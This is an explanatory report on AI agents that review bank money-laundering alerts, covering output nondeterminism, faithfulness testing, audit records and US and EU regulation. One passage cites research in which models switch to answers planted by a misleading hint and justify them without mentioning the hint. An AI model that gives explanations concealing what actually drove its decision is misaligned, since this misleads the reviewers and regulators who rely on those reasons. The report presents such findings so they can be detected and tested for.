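| Give the reasons that produced it | Yes | As arithmetic, which people can seldom follow | Not reliably |

The rule in the bakery example raised an alert only because $36,000 was more than both $20,000 and 2.5 times the usual deposits. That fully explains the alert, but it gives no reason to think the bakery did anything wrong. Robodebt's officials could also show exactly how the system had calculated each debt, but the debts were still unlawful. An agent is better at giving reasons for its decision than at showing what caused it. It writes an argument for its recommendation, with evidence on both sides, that an analyst can dispute.

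### Why identical input can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same text, but in practice the text often differs.

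Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A model's server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, which shifts the probabilities very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the model may choose the other one, and the text that follows may change too. An agent's answer about an alert can therefore depend on how busy the provider's server was.

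The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but in an alert review the token that changes could be part of a search term.

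The model itself may also change, because providers often sell a model under a general name, or alias, which they later point to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that the name deepseek-chat had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers also offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model the provider had evaluated. A provider can also change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing its name.

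In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how often model services change. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they detected 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Almost all the changes affected open models that other companies host. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. A bank could run this test for about 14 cents a year per service, but only about a quarter of the services on the marketplace the researchers checked return the necessary probabilities.

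### How often models and agents repeat themselves

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times per task at each of two temperatures. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature 0.

| Model | Questions about company reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
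| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They conclude that large models are unsuitable for regulated work because they are inherently less repeatable. The evidence for this is weak. Five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences, and Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a model twice as large as GPT-OSS 120B by changing only the software that ran it. Even a perfect score over 16 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 81%. Two texts can also differ in wording but recommend the same disposition.

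For an agent, comparing decisions and the steps that led to them is more useful. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two recent models on 50 invented compliance alerts and 50 invented data errors, running each case three times. The models used their providers' default settings, so some of the variation may come from random sampling. The figures are the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

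| What the runs had in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, search terms and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The 95% average in the first row makes the decisions look more consistent than they were. With three runs per case, it means that the runs disagreed on up to about 15% of cases. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reported that in an earlier set of tests, all runs agreed on 68% to 100% of compliance alerts, depending on the model. The share of cases on which all runs agree also depends on the number of runs. An agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give that answer on all three of three runs 73% of the time, but on all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time.

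Differences in an agent's steps can matter even when its decision stays the same. In one of the *DFAH-Bench* cases, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes to a data error. In one of three runs, it used a slightly different search term and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. It escalated the case in all three runs, but the failed search could have changed the outcome of a less clear-cut case.

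Some variation between runs is harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times each on 19 office tasks. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. When a model used nearly the same tools in the same order each time, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% when the order varied more. Differences in the search terms and other tool inputs did not predict errors. Vague instructions made these inputs vary much more, which is another reason for a bank to clear up ambiguities in its procedures.

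However, a model can make the same decision consistently and still be wrong. In another *DFAH-Bench* test, two models judged whether written rules allowed a bank's assistant to take an action. A specialised model that picks from fixed answers repeated its usual verdict 98.7% of the time but was right 54.5% of the time. A general language model was less consistent, at 93.1%, but was right 82.6% of the time.

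### Fixed versions, fixed forms and repeated runs

A bank can reduce variation by using a dated version of the model instead of an alias, but providers retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service listed it only until September. Once a version is gone, nobody can rerun a decision on it, however good the records are. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines can keep the model file indefinitely, but it can't use the strongest commercial models.

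*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes running fixed tests on every new version and blocking any version that fails. Each update also requires a new round of random rechecks, which cost $15,000 in the earlier example.

Special software can remove the effect of batching. Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. The slowdown can also affect other users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's output fell by 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests had to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) reports a method that is 15% to 324% faster than software of this kind. Such software may still not make results fully repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) found that two widely used serving programs, running in modes designed for repeatability, gave different numbers when conditions other than the batch changed, such as whether the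 server reused earlier work. A bank that runs its own model can also choose a number format that rounds less. In tests reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), this reduced fluctuations in the model's probabilities by a factor of about five to eleven.

Fixed answer forms help because a short answer has fewer places to diverge, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. They add almost no overhead, but they make only the answer more uniform, and two identical forms can still result from different searches.

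The bank can also run the agent three times and let it close an alert only if all three runs agree. At $0.50 a run, a review then costs $1.50. If the agent would close a particular suspicious alert on 30% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of closing it on all three is 2.7%. But if it would close a typical harmless alert on 95% of runs, analysts receive 14% of such alerts instead of 5%. Repeated runs also can't correct an error that the agent makes every time. In one *DFAH-Bench* case, a small model returned "investigate" on all three runs, although the rule clearly required it to escalate.

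### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

An explanation is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it describes what determined the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an explanation can be unfaithful by including reasons that played no part or by leaving out something that did. The difference between plausible and faithful matters to a supervisor because explanations can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

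Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's explanations by adding a misleading hint to a question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the hint but justified it without mentioning the hint. It cites another in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. In a bank, an earlier analyst's note that the customer "seems fine" could act as such a hint.

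Hidden influences also occur outside artificial tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found reasoning was often unfaithful even without planted hints, and notes that the problem varies with the model and the task. Summaries of the research disagree on whether larger models reason more faithfully. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes their reasoning as less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes it as generally more faithful.

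Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, according to work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this dependence as one of three conditions for faithfulness. Changing the reasoning must change the answer, and the reasoning must also be enough to determine the answer and include everything in the input that affected it. An agent that has to compare several months of deposits probably relies on its notes more than a model that answers a simple question. The agent's tool log also limits the possible reasons for its decision, since a record it never opened can't have affected the decision unless the same facts appeared elsewhere.

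### The counterfactual check

A bank can test an agent's stated reasons by changing the facts the agent cited as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes the principle behind this test.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* uses counterfactual checks, which change the evidence to test whether the agent adjusts its citations, reasons and decision to fit. The software bases these changes on the main reasons the agent gave and discards impossible changes, such as a negative payment. When the researchers removed a key record, even the best system scored only 0.76 out of 1 on this test.

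In the bakery example, the agent recommended closing the alert because of a new market stall. A bank could test this with four altered files.

| Change to the file | What should happen | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the branch note, the $600 payment and the website listing | The agent no longer mentions the stall or recommends closing | The stall was not the real reason |
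| Raise June's supplier payments from $12,000 to $16,750, or 25% of takings | It still recommends closing, and no longer lists these payments as evidence against | It did not really assess the payments |
| Lower them to $6,000 | It recommends escalating | The evidence against closing had little influence |
| Change the owner's name | Nothing else changes | The name affected the decision |

The first test has to remove all three traces of the stall. If only the branch note were missing, the agent could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the payment and the website. The altered file must also be consistent, so changing a payment means changing the monthly totals too.

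The agent's answers can vary even when the file is the same, so one run of each file isn't enough to show whether a change mattered. Suppose the agent recommends closing on 19 of 20 runs with the original file. If it does so on 18 of 20 without the stall, the stall hardly mattered, but if the number falls to 2, it mattered a great deal. At $0.50 a run, running the original and the four altered files 20 times each costs $50 per alert. A sample of 100 alerts would cost $5,000, which a bank could afford before introducing a new version. Testing all 10,000 alerts would cost $500,000, ten times as much as paying analysts $5 each to review them.

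In a *DFAH-Bench* experiment, two models decided whether to let a bank's assistant grant a referral offer. Khatchadourian varied whether the current date was missing, before the offer expired or after. The general language model blocked all 40 requests dated after the expiry. The specialised model approved all 40 requests that had no date. Of the requests dated after the expiry, it approved 18 of 20 when the file included the assistant's written reasoning, but only 1 of 20 when it didn't. Removing the reasoning also made the file shorter, so the argument may not fully explain the difference. But a bank that uses one model to check another should test whether the second model decides differently without the first one's explanation.

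The check can only find influences that someone thinks to test, and an agent can pass it and still be wrong. For example, the bakery's stall might be the real reason for the recommendation, but it wouldn't account for $19,000 of the takings.

### What the record must contain

A bank can reconstruct a decision without rerunning it if it stored the right things at the time.

| Part of the record | What to keep |
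|---|---|
| Alert | Its number and time, the customer and the transactions |
| Rule | The version in force, with its thresholds and exclusions |
| Data | Every record and web page as the agent received it |
| Model and instructions | The dated model name, its settings, the full instructions and the version of each tool |
| Tool calls | Every request and its result in order, including errors and retries |
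| Output | The model's original text as well as the completed form |
| Code checks | Each check, its version and its result |
| Human action | Who decided what and why, which records they opened and how long they spent |

The bank needs copies of the data the agent used because customer files and websites change. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can show that a record has changed since the review, but not what it contained before. The time a person spent reviewing the case matters because an approval after ten seconds is weak evidence that they checked it.

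Logs can be misleading in ways that are hard to notice. In the experiments for *Replayable Financial Agents*, the software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not read a model's decision on a compliance alert. These entries looked the same in the logs as real decisions. A bank's log should mark such failures and distinguish a search that found nothing from one whose result is missing.

Consistent records can also be incomplete. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs. The records still looked valid and agreed with each other perfectly. A check for required tools detected the deletion in only half of the runs, while a comparison with a second log, kept by the software that ran the tools, detected it in all of them. A bank should therefore have the software that runs the tools keep a separate log.

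Suppose the system closed the alert on the smaller bakery, whose cash rose from $8,000 to $24,000, and police arrest its owner a year later. The record shows that the agent opened the supplier payments and listed them as evidence against closing, but that no check compared those payments with the takings. The bank doesn't know why the model gave more weight to the market stall. But it knows which check to add, and it can search its records for other alerts that the agent closed despite the same kind of evidence.

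### Analysts' notes are justifications too

One objection is that this holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. Analysts also write up their reasons after deciding, and people are often confidently wrong about why they decided something. Two analysts who both write "consistent with the line of business" may have closed an alert for quite different reasons.

The objection is right that notes exist mainly so that someone else can check the outcome against the evidence. An agent's form can allow this at least as well as an analyst's notes, since ordinary code can verify the form's citations and amounts. A bank therefore shouldn't reject an agent merely because its written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, although a justification may not be enough where the law entitles a customer to the actual reasons.

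An analyst may remember something about the case that never reached the file, such as a phone call to the branch, but an agent that starts a new session for each alert remembers nothing. If someone asks it a year later why it closed an alert, it can only write a new explanation from the record, and the bank should not present that as the original reason. An unnoticed bias also does more damage in an agent. An analyst who trusts bakeries too much may wrongly close a few alerts a month, but an agent with the same bias reviews the alerts for every bakery the bank serves.

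However, the bank can find such a habit by running the agent on a hundred versions of the same file. This test would be harder to run on an analyst, who would recognise the case by the second or third version.

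## Legal responsibility and what supervisors ask for

The second half of the fifth premise is that the firm can answer for its agent's decisions. A bank has to answer for them anyway, since neither US nor EU law lets it pass its legal duties to software. But it can't easily know in advance what evidence will satisfy an examiner or a court. US regulators have chosen not to set detailed requirements for agents. EU law is more specific, but mainly about decisions against a customer, such as freezing an account. It is much less specific about suspicious alerts closed by mistake.

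### Guidance that covers neither rules nor agents

On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk management, the practice of testing, approving and monitoring a bank's quantitative models. The new guidance, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes fixed rules that don't use such theory, and a footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

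| Part of the alert process | Covered by the guidance |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that raises the alert | No, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it |
| Statistical model that scores transactions | Yes |
| Agent that reviews the alert | No |

The guidance therefore applies when a bank replaces a rule with a scoring model but not when it replaces the rule with an agent, since rules and agents are each excluded. Regulators excluded agents because they are new, so the exclusion doesn't show that agents are safe or that they need as little oversight as rules. The exclusion for rules may also be narrower than it seems, since a bank that sets a threshold by sampling and calculating confidence limits is arguably using statistical theory.

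For anything the guidance leaves out, the footnote refers banks to their own risk management and governance. Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha, which uses two of Nasdaq Verafin's agents, is just above that size, so the guidance is relevant to its scoring models, though not to its agents.

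The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance. It stated that a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, would follow "in the near future". The request was still only planned in early July, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine examination* (2026). In September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described the federal position as a gap.

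A bank can apply the guidance's principles to an agent voluntarily. One of them is "effective challenge", which means that people with enough expertise, independence and influence criticise a model and can get it changed. U.S. Bank's monitoring would not have met this standard, because the employee who ran the software also wrote its validation reports. Another principle is to validate a model before its first use, or to limit its use if the bank needs it sooner. A shadow run provides this validation for an agent.

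The principle of comparing a model's results with real outcomes is harder to apply here, because a bank seldom learns whether a closed alert was suspicious. The nearest substitute is to have reviewers recheck a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the original decision.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance does not cover.

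Under the framework, a bank may classify a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the system is given, and how much human oversight it has. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The table applies its three criteria to some hypothetical systems at a bank.

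| System | Possible consequence | What it can do alone | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that drafts case summaries | An investigator overlooks a related account | Nothing final | An investigator decides the case |
| Agent that recommends closing alerts | A supervisor closes a suspicious alert | Nothing final | One-minute approval |
| Agent that closes alerts | Nobody examines a suspicious customer | Record a disposition | Rechecks of a sample |
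| Script that releases held payments | Money reaches a sanctioned person | Send money | None until afterwards |

The script is the simplest of the four but probably the most dangerous, because the bank may be unable to recover the money. An agent that closes alerts is a less urgent concern, since a bank can reopen closed alerts.

Under the third criterion, a bank could move an agent to a lower-risk tier by adding a supervisor who approves everything it recommends, even though that supervisor might catch very few errors. A bank should therefore classify the agent by the share of errors its supervisors catch, which it can estimate with seeded cases.

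*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors a bank could consider, including whether an action is reversible, what data the system uses and how wide its permissions are. Before deployment, a bank may document what the agent is for, what it must not do, which systems it can access and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This emphasis suits alert review, because an agent that wrongly closes ten suspicious alerts in 9,000 has an error rate of about 0.1% but may have missed all the cases that mattered.

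The framework does not bind banks, and the OCC says that it sets no supervisory expectations and that banks are not expected to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely because it shows what examiners may ask about. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

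Examiners may now have less power to act on poor answers. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Most early signs of trouble with a reviewing agent would be process failures, such as missing logs or untested supervisors. An examiner might therefore notice that a bank cannot tell how often its agent is wrong, yet find it hard to criticise the bank formally until the agent has done some damage.

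### What examiners ask

Federal examiners now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, according to Reuters sources cited by Tolomia. The agencies have treated these discussions mainly as fact-finding. Their questions go well beyond alert review and come without sample answers, but a bank could answer them using much of the evidence it would gather to supervise a reviewing agent.

| What examiners ask about | What a bank could show |
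|---|---|
| Technical limits on the system | The agent's tools, and the rules that ordinary code enforces |
| How people review its work | The share of seeded errors that supervisors caught |
| Emergency shutdown, and who may order it | The named staff, and how long the last rehearsal took |
| Backup plans | How many alerts the remaining analysts can review each day |
| Use of data without authorisation | A log of requests that the tools rejected |
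| Vendors and their subcontractors | Contracts, the model provider's identity and a plan for leaving |

A written policy would also answer most of these questions, but less convincingly. When the TD Bank executive claimed that the bank tested below every threshold, a policy would have supported the claim even though a list of test dates would have disproved it.

By October, three US regulators were also asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed models and could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank that buys its agent from a vendor and doesn't know which model it uses might be unable to answer the question about Chinese models.

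State regulators went further in publishing what their examiners may look for. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the states' umbrella group released a guide in September 2026 with questions, documents to request and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported in November that the states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision of banks and other financial firms. Many banks too small for the April guidance to matter much may therefore get their first detailed questions about agents from a state examiner.

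### Effectiveness or paperwork

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging anti-money-laundering programmes by how effective they are rather than by procedure. This change could matter a great deal for agents.

Suppose analysts catch 180 of the 200 suspicious alerts in the worked example, and their notes on the 20 they miss are brief and unremarkable. An agent catches 190, but its form for each of the ten it misses lists evidence against closing the alert. An examiner who looks at results should prefer the agent because it misses half as many, but one who reads individual files may think worse of it because its mistakes come with a written warning that the bank did not follow.

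Nobody can see the figures of 180 and 190 directly. A bank could report how many suspicious activity reports it files, but an agent can raise that number by escalating more harmless alerts. Feedback from law enforcement would be better evidence, if banks got enough of it. Without enough feedback, a bank would have to show the results of shadow runs and blind rechecks, which are also a kind of paperwork.

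Such tests can also reveal that the bank's old process was poor, and banks might avoid them if every newly discovered case counted as proof of past failure. In a joint statement in December 2018, US regulators wrote that they would not automatically assume a bank's existing process is deficient if an AI-based monitoring system finds suspicious activity that the process missed. This gives a bank some protection when it tests an agent against its analysts, but not if it finds a serious gap and leaves it open.

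### Fraud detection under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its most detailed duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list has no entry for banks' reviews of money-laundering alerts. A bank's reviewing agent will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk category, unless the bank also uses its output for something on the list. For example, the fraud exclusion may no longer apply if an agent's findings feed into customers' credit scores.

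Public authorities get no such exception when they decide who receives essential welfare benefits or has to repay them. A system like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would probably count as high-risk today. Its developer would have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

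A separate part of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Commission guidelines from the same month indicate that the ban can apply to a bank that screens customers because money-laundering law requires it. An agent that examines unexplained deposits relies on facts about transactions, so the ban should not affect it. An agent that rated customers as likely launderers from their nationality and age alone would very likely fall under the ban.

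### Limits on automated decisions

EU data protection law matters more for most reviewing agents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it. The regulation's preamble lists monitoring of fraud and tax evasion among the purposes such a law may allow, though the person still needs safeguards.

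When an agent closes an alert, nothing happens to the customer, so Article 22 is unlikely to apply. It becomes relevant when the agent blocks an account or ends a customer relationship. The article therefore protects customers from the agent's false alarms but does little about the suspicious alerts the agent misses, which worry money-laundering supervisors more.

A bank can't avoid Article 22 just by calling the agent's output a recommendation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to someone SCHUFA had scored. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. For the same reason, an agent's advice to block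 an account could count as a decision if analysts nearly always follow it.

The customer may also be entitled to an explanation. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company had to explain, in a form the person could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not be enough. An agent's written reasons are easy to understand but may not be the ones that produced its answer. A bank takes less legal risk if an analyst checks the evidence and then decides to block the account, since the analyst can give reasons that do not depend on how the model works.

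A new EU money-laundering regulation will set a more specific standard from July 10, 2027. Banks may use AI in their decisions, but decisions to refuse or end a customer relationship, or to check a customer more or less closely, will need "meaningful human intervention". Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report to the authorities.

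### Whether a one-minute approval counts

In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities say that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A company cannot avoid the rule by having someone routinely approve the output without influencing it.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to suspected fraud. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than a symbolic act. The company needed evidence of what its reviewers had done, not just that it employed them.

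The time needed for a meaningful review depends on the decision. If an agent recommends freezing a payment because two names match, a supervisor can compare the dates of birth in a minute and overrule the agent if they differ. If the bank wanted to close the bakery's account, a one-minute approval would probably not meet the European standard, because the supervisor would not have time to compare the takings with the supplier payments.

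Seeded cases could give the bank the kind of evidence that Uber lacked. If the bank plants 20 wrong recommendations to block accounts and the analysts reject 15, it has good evidence that the analysts influence the outcome. If they reject only one, the bank should assume that a court could treat the agent as the decision-maker.

US regulators haven't set such a standard for alert reviews. A one-minute approval fits the OCC framework's description of a human in the loop, as Morrison Foerster summarises it. A human on the loop must have the "practical ability to intervene", which is a stricter test in some ways. Someone responsible for 20 agents that finish 120 alerts an hour has the authority to intervene, but may have no practical way of noticing when to.

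### The bank, the vendor and the analyst

A bank that outsources alert reviews remains responsible to its regulator, as Coinbase Europe did for its outsourced monitoring. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve expects a bank to understand and monitor a vendor's model even if it can't see the underlying code or data. The guidance doesn't cover agents, but a bank could hardly argue that it needs to know less about an agent than about a vendor's model.

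Suppose a vendor switches its agent to a new language model without telling the bank, and the agent starts closing suspicious alerts. Reviewing all the affected alerts again costs the bank $2 million. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $400,000, the bank pays at least $1.6 million, plus any fine. A right to advance notice of model changes would be worth more to the bank than a slightly lower price.

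The bank also needs access to the evidence. FIS planned to keep its agent's audit records on its own infrastructure, which may be efficient and secure. But a bank that is in a dispute with its vendor, or switching to another, would still have to explain old decisions to its examiner, so its contract should guarantee it copies of the full records in a form it can read without the vendor's software.

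The Bank Service Company Act lets US bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Tolomia reports that examiners ask whether subcontractors meet comparable security and governance standards. For an agent, the most important subcontractor is often the company that provides the language model, and the bank may have no contract with that company.

The analyst's position is the most awkward. If an analyst in the smaller bakery's case took 50 seconds to approve the agent's recommendation to close the alert, the log would contain the analyst's name, but not the manager's decision to allow one minute per alert or the decision to set the limit for automatic closure at $25,000. An investigation based only on the log would blame the analyst, who had the least control over the process.

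FinCEN can fine individual employees under US law, but it penalised U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer for failures in the bank's programme, not for one badly judged alert. It is sensible to place blame at that level, and a bank should record who set the pace, limits and staffing for alert reviews and who accepted the resulting error rate. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes. For alert reviews, that person should be able to slow the agent down or hire more analysts.

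### When a closed alert becomes evidence

A US bank generally has to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. The bank's own records can be evidence that it had reason to suspect. If the bakery's owner turns out to be a launderer, the agent's form shows that the bank had noticed the low supplier payments, and a regulator could argue that the bank ignored a reason to suspect laundering.

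The same form could help the bank, because it shows that the agent looked at the relevant records, weighed evidence on both sides and followed a written policy. One reasonable decision that proves wrong is weak evidence of a bad programme. FinCEN's larger penalties require a wilful violation, which in civil cases includes reckless conduct. A single wrongly closed alert seldom meets that standard, but a bank that learns of a pattern of such errors and does nothing could meet it.

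Suppose the bank searches its records after the arrest and finds 140 other alerts that the agent closed despite the same kind of evidence. The bank can repair the fault by having analysts review those alerts within a month and adding a check to the agent. But if a manager sees the number and puts the review off until next year, the search results are proof that the bank knew. U.S. Bank was in this position after its own staff sampled the transactions below its limits.

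A 2025 US case shows that a bank can avoid liability by leaving warnings unread. Criminals had tricked Studco, a building-supplies manufacturer, into sending more than $550,000 to an account at 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union. The credit union's software warned that the name on the payments did not match the account, but it produced so many warnings that nobody routinely read them. An appeals court held that the credit union was not liable for accepting the mismatched payments, because liability required actual knowledge of the mismatch.

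An agent would have read every warning, but the ruling doesn't settle whether a bank knows something that only its software has read. If courts decide that it does, a bank that installs an agent may take on liability that it avoided by ignoring its alerts. That would give banks a perverse incentive to keep ignoring alerts, though doing so wouldn't help with money laundering, where "reason to suspect" can be enough. An unread alert offers even less protection for sanctions, since a bank can be liable without any knowledge.

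When an analyst dismisses an alert against the agent's advice, the file contains a written warning next to the decision to close it. If the agent recommends escalating 1,000 alerts and the analyst closes 600 of them as harmless, a later conviction in even one of those 600 cases will make that file look damning. An analyst who understands this will escalate nearly everything the agent recommends, and the bank will file more reports of little use. The bank can reduce this pressure by having a second person review a random sample of these closures and by judging analysts on the whole sample, not on the one case that went wrong.

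US banks do not have to document a decision not to file a report, but an agent's log records it automatically. Deleting the logs to avoid leaving evidence would be a mistake, because the bank could not then find the agent's other errors or show that a closure was reasonable.

### Whether regulators should write detailed rules

Several critics think the lack of firm rules puts banks and the public at risk. State attorneys general want Congress to regulate AI in finance more tightly after federal agencies left AI agents out of their guidance all year, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

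Banks have their own reason to want clearer rules. An examiner might tell a bank that spent heavily on rechecks that it should have done something else, yet raise no objection with a competitor that spent nothing. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance "is fit for the future".

Regulators argue for waiting because agents change quickly. The OCC calls its framework a living document and intends to update it regularly. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. Detailed technical rules could indeed age badly. For instance, running an agent at temperature 0 doesn't reliably make its decisions repeatable, though a rule requiring it would have seemed reasonable.

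That objection is much weaker against a requirement to measure errors. Regulators could require any bank whose agent closes alerts alone to recheck a random sample of them blind and report the highest error rate consistent with the result. The requirement would work for any model, and it would have exposed U.S. Bank's caps if it had covered suppressed alerts. Examiners would learn more from the reported rate than from a description of the bank's governance.

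Rechecking closures would be expensive for small banks. A bank whose agent closes only 200 alerts a month would need more than a year to collect the 3,000 closures required for a limit of 0.1%, and rechecking every one would remove most of the saving. Regulators could accept a looser limit from such banks or let banks that use the same agent combine their results, although an agent that works well on one bank's customers may do worse on another's.
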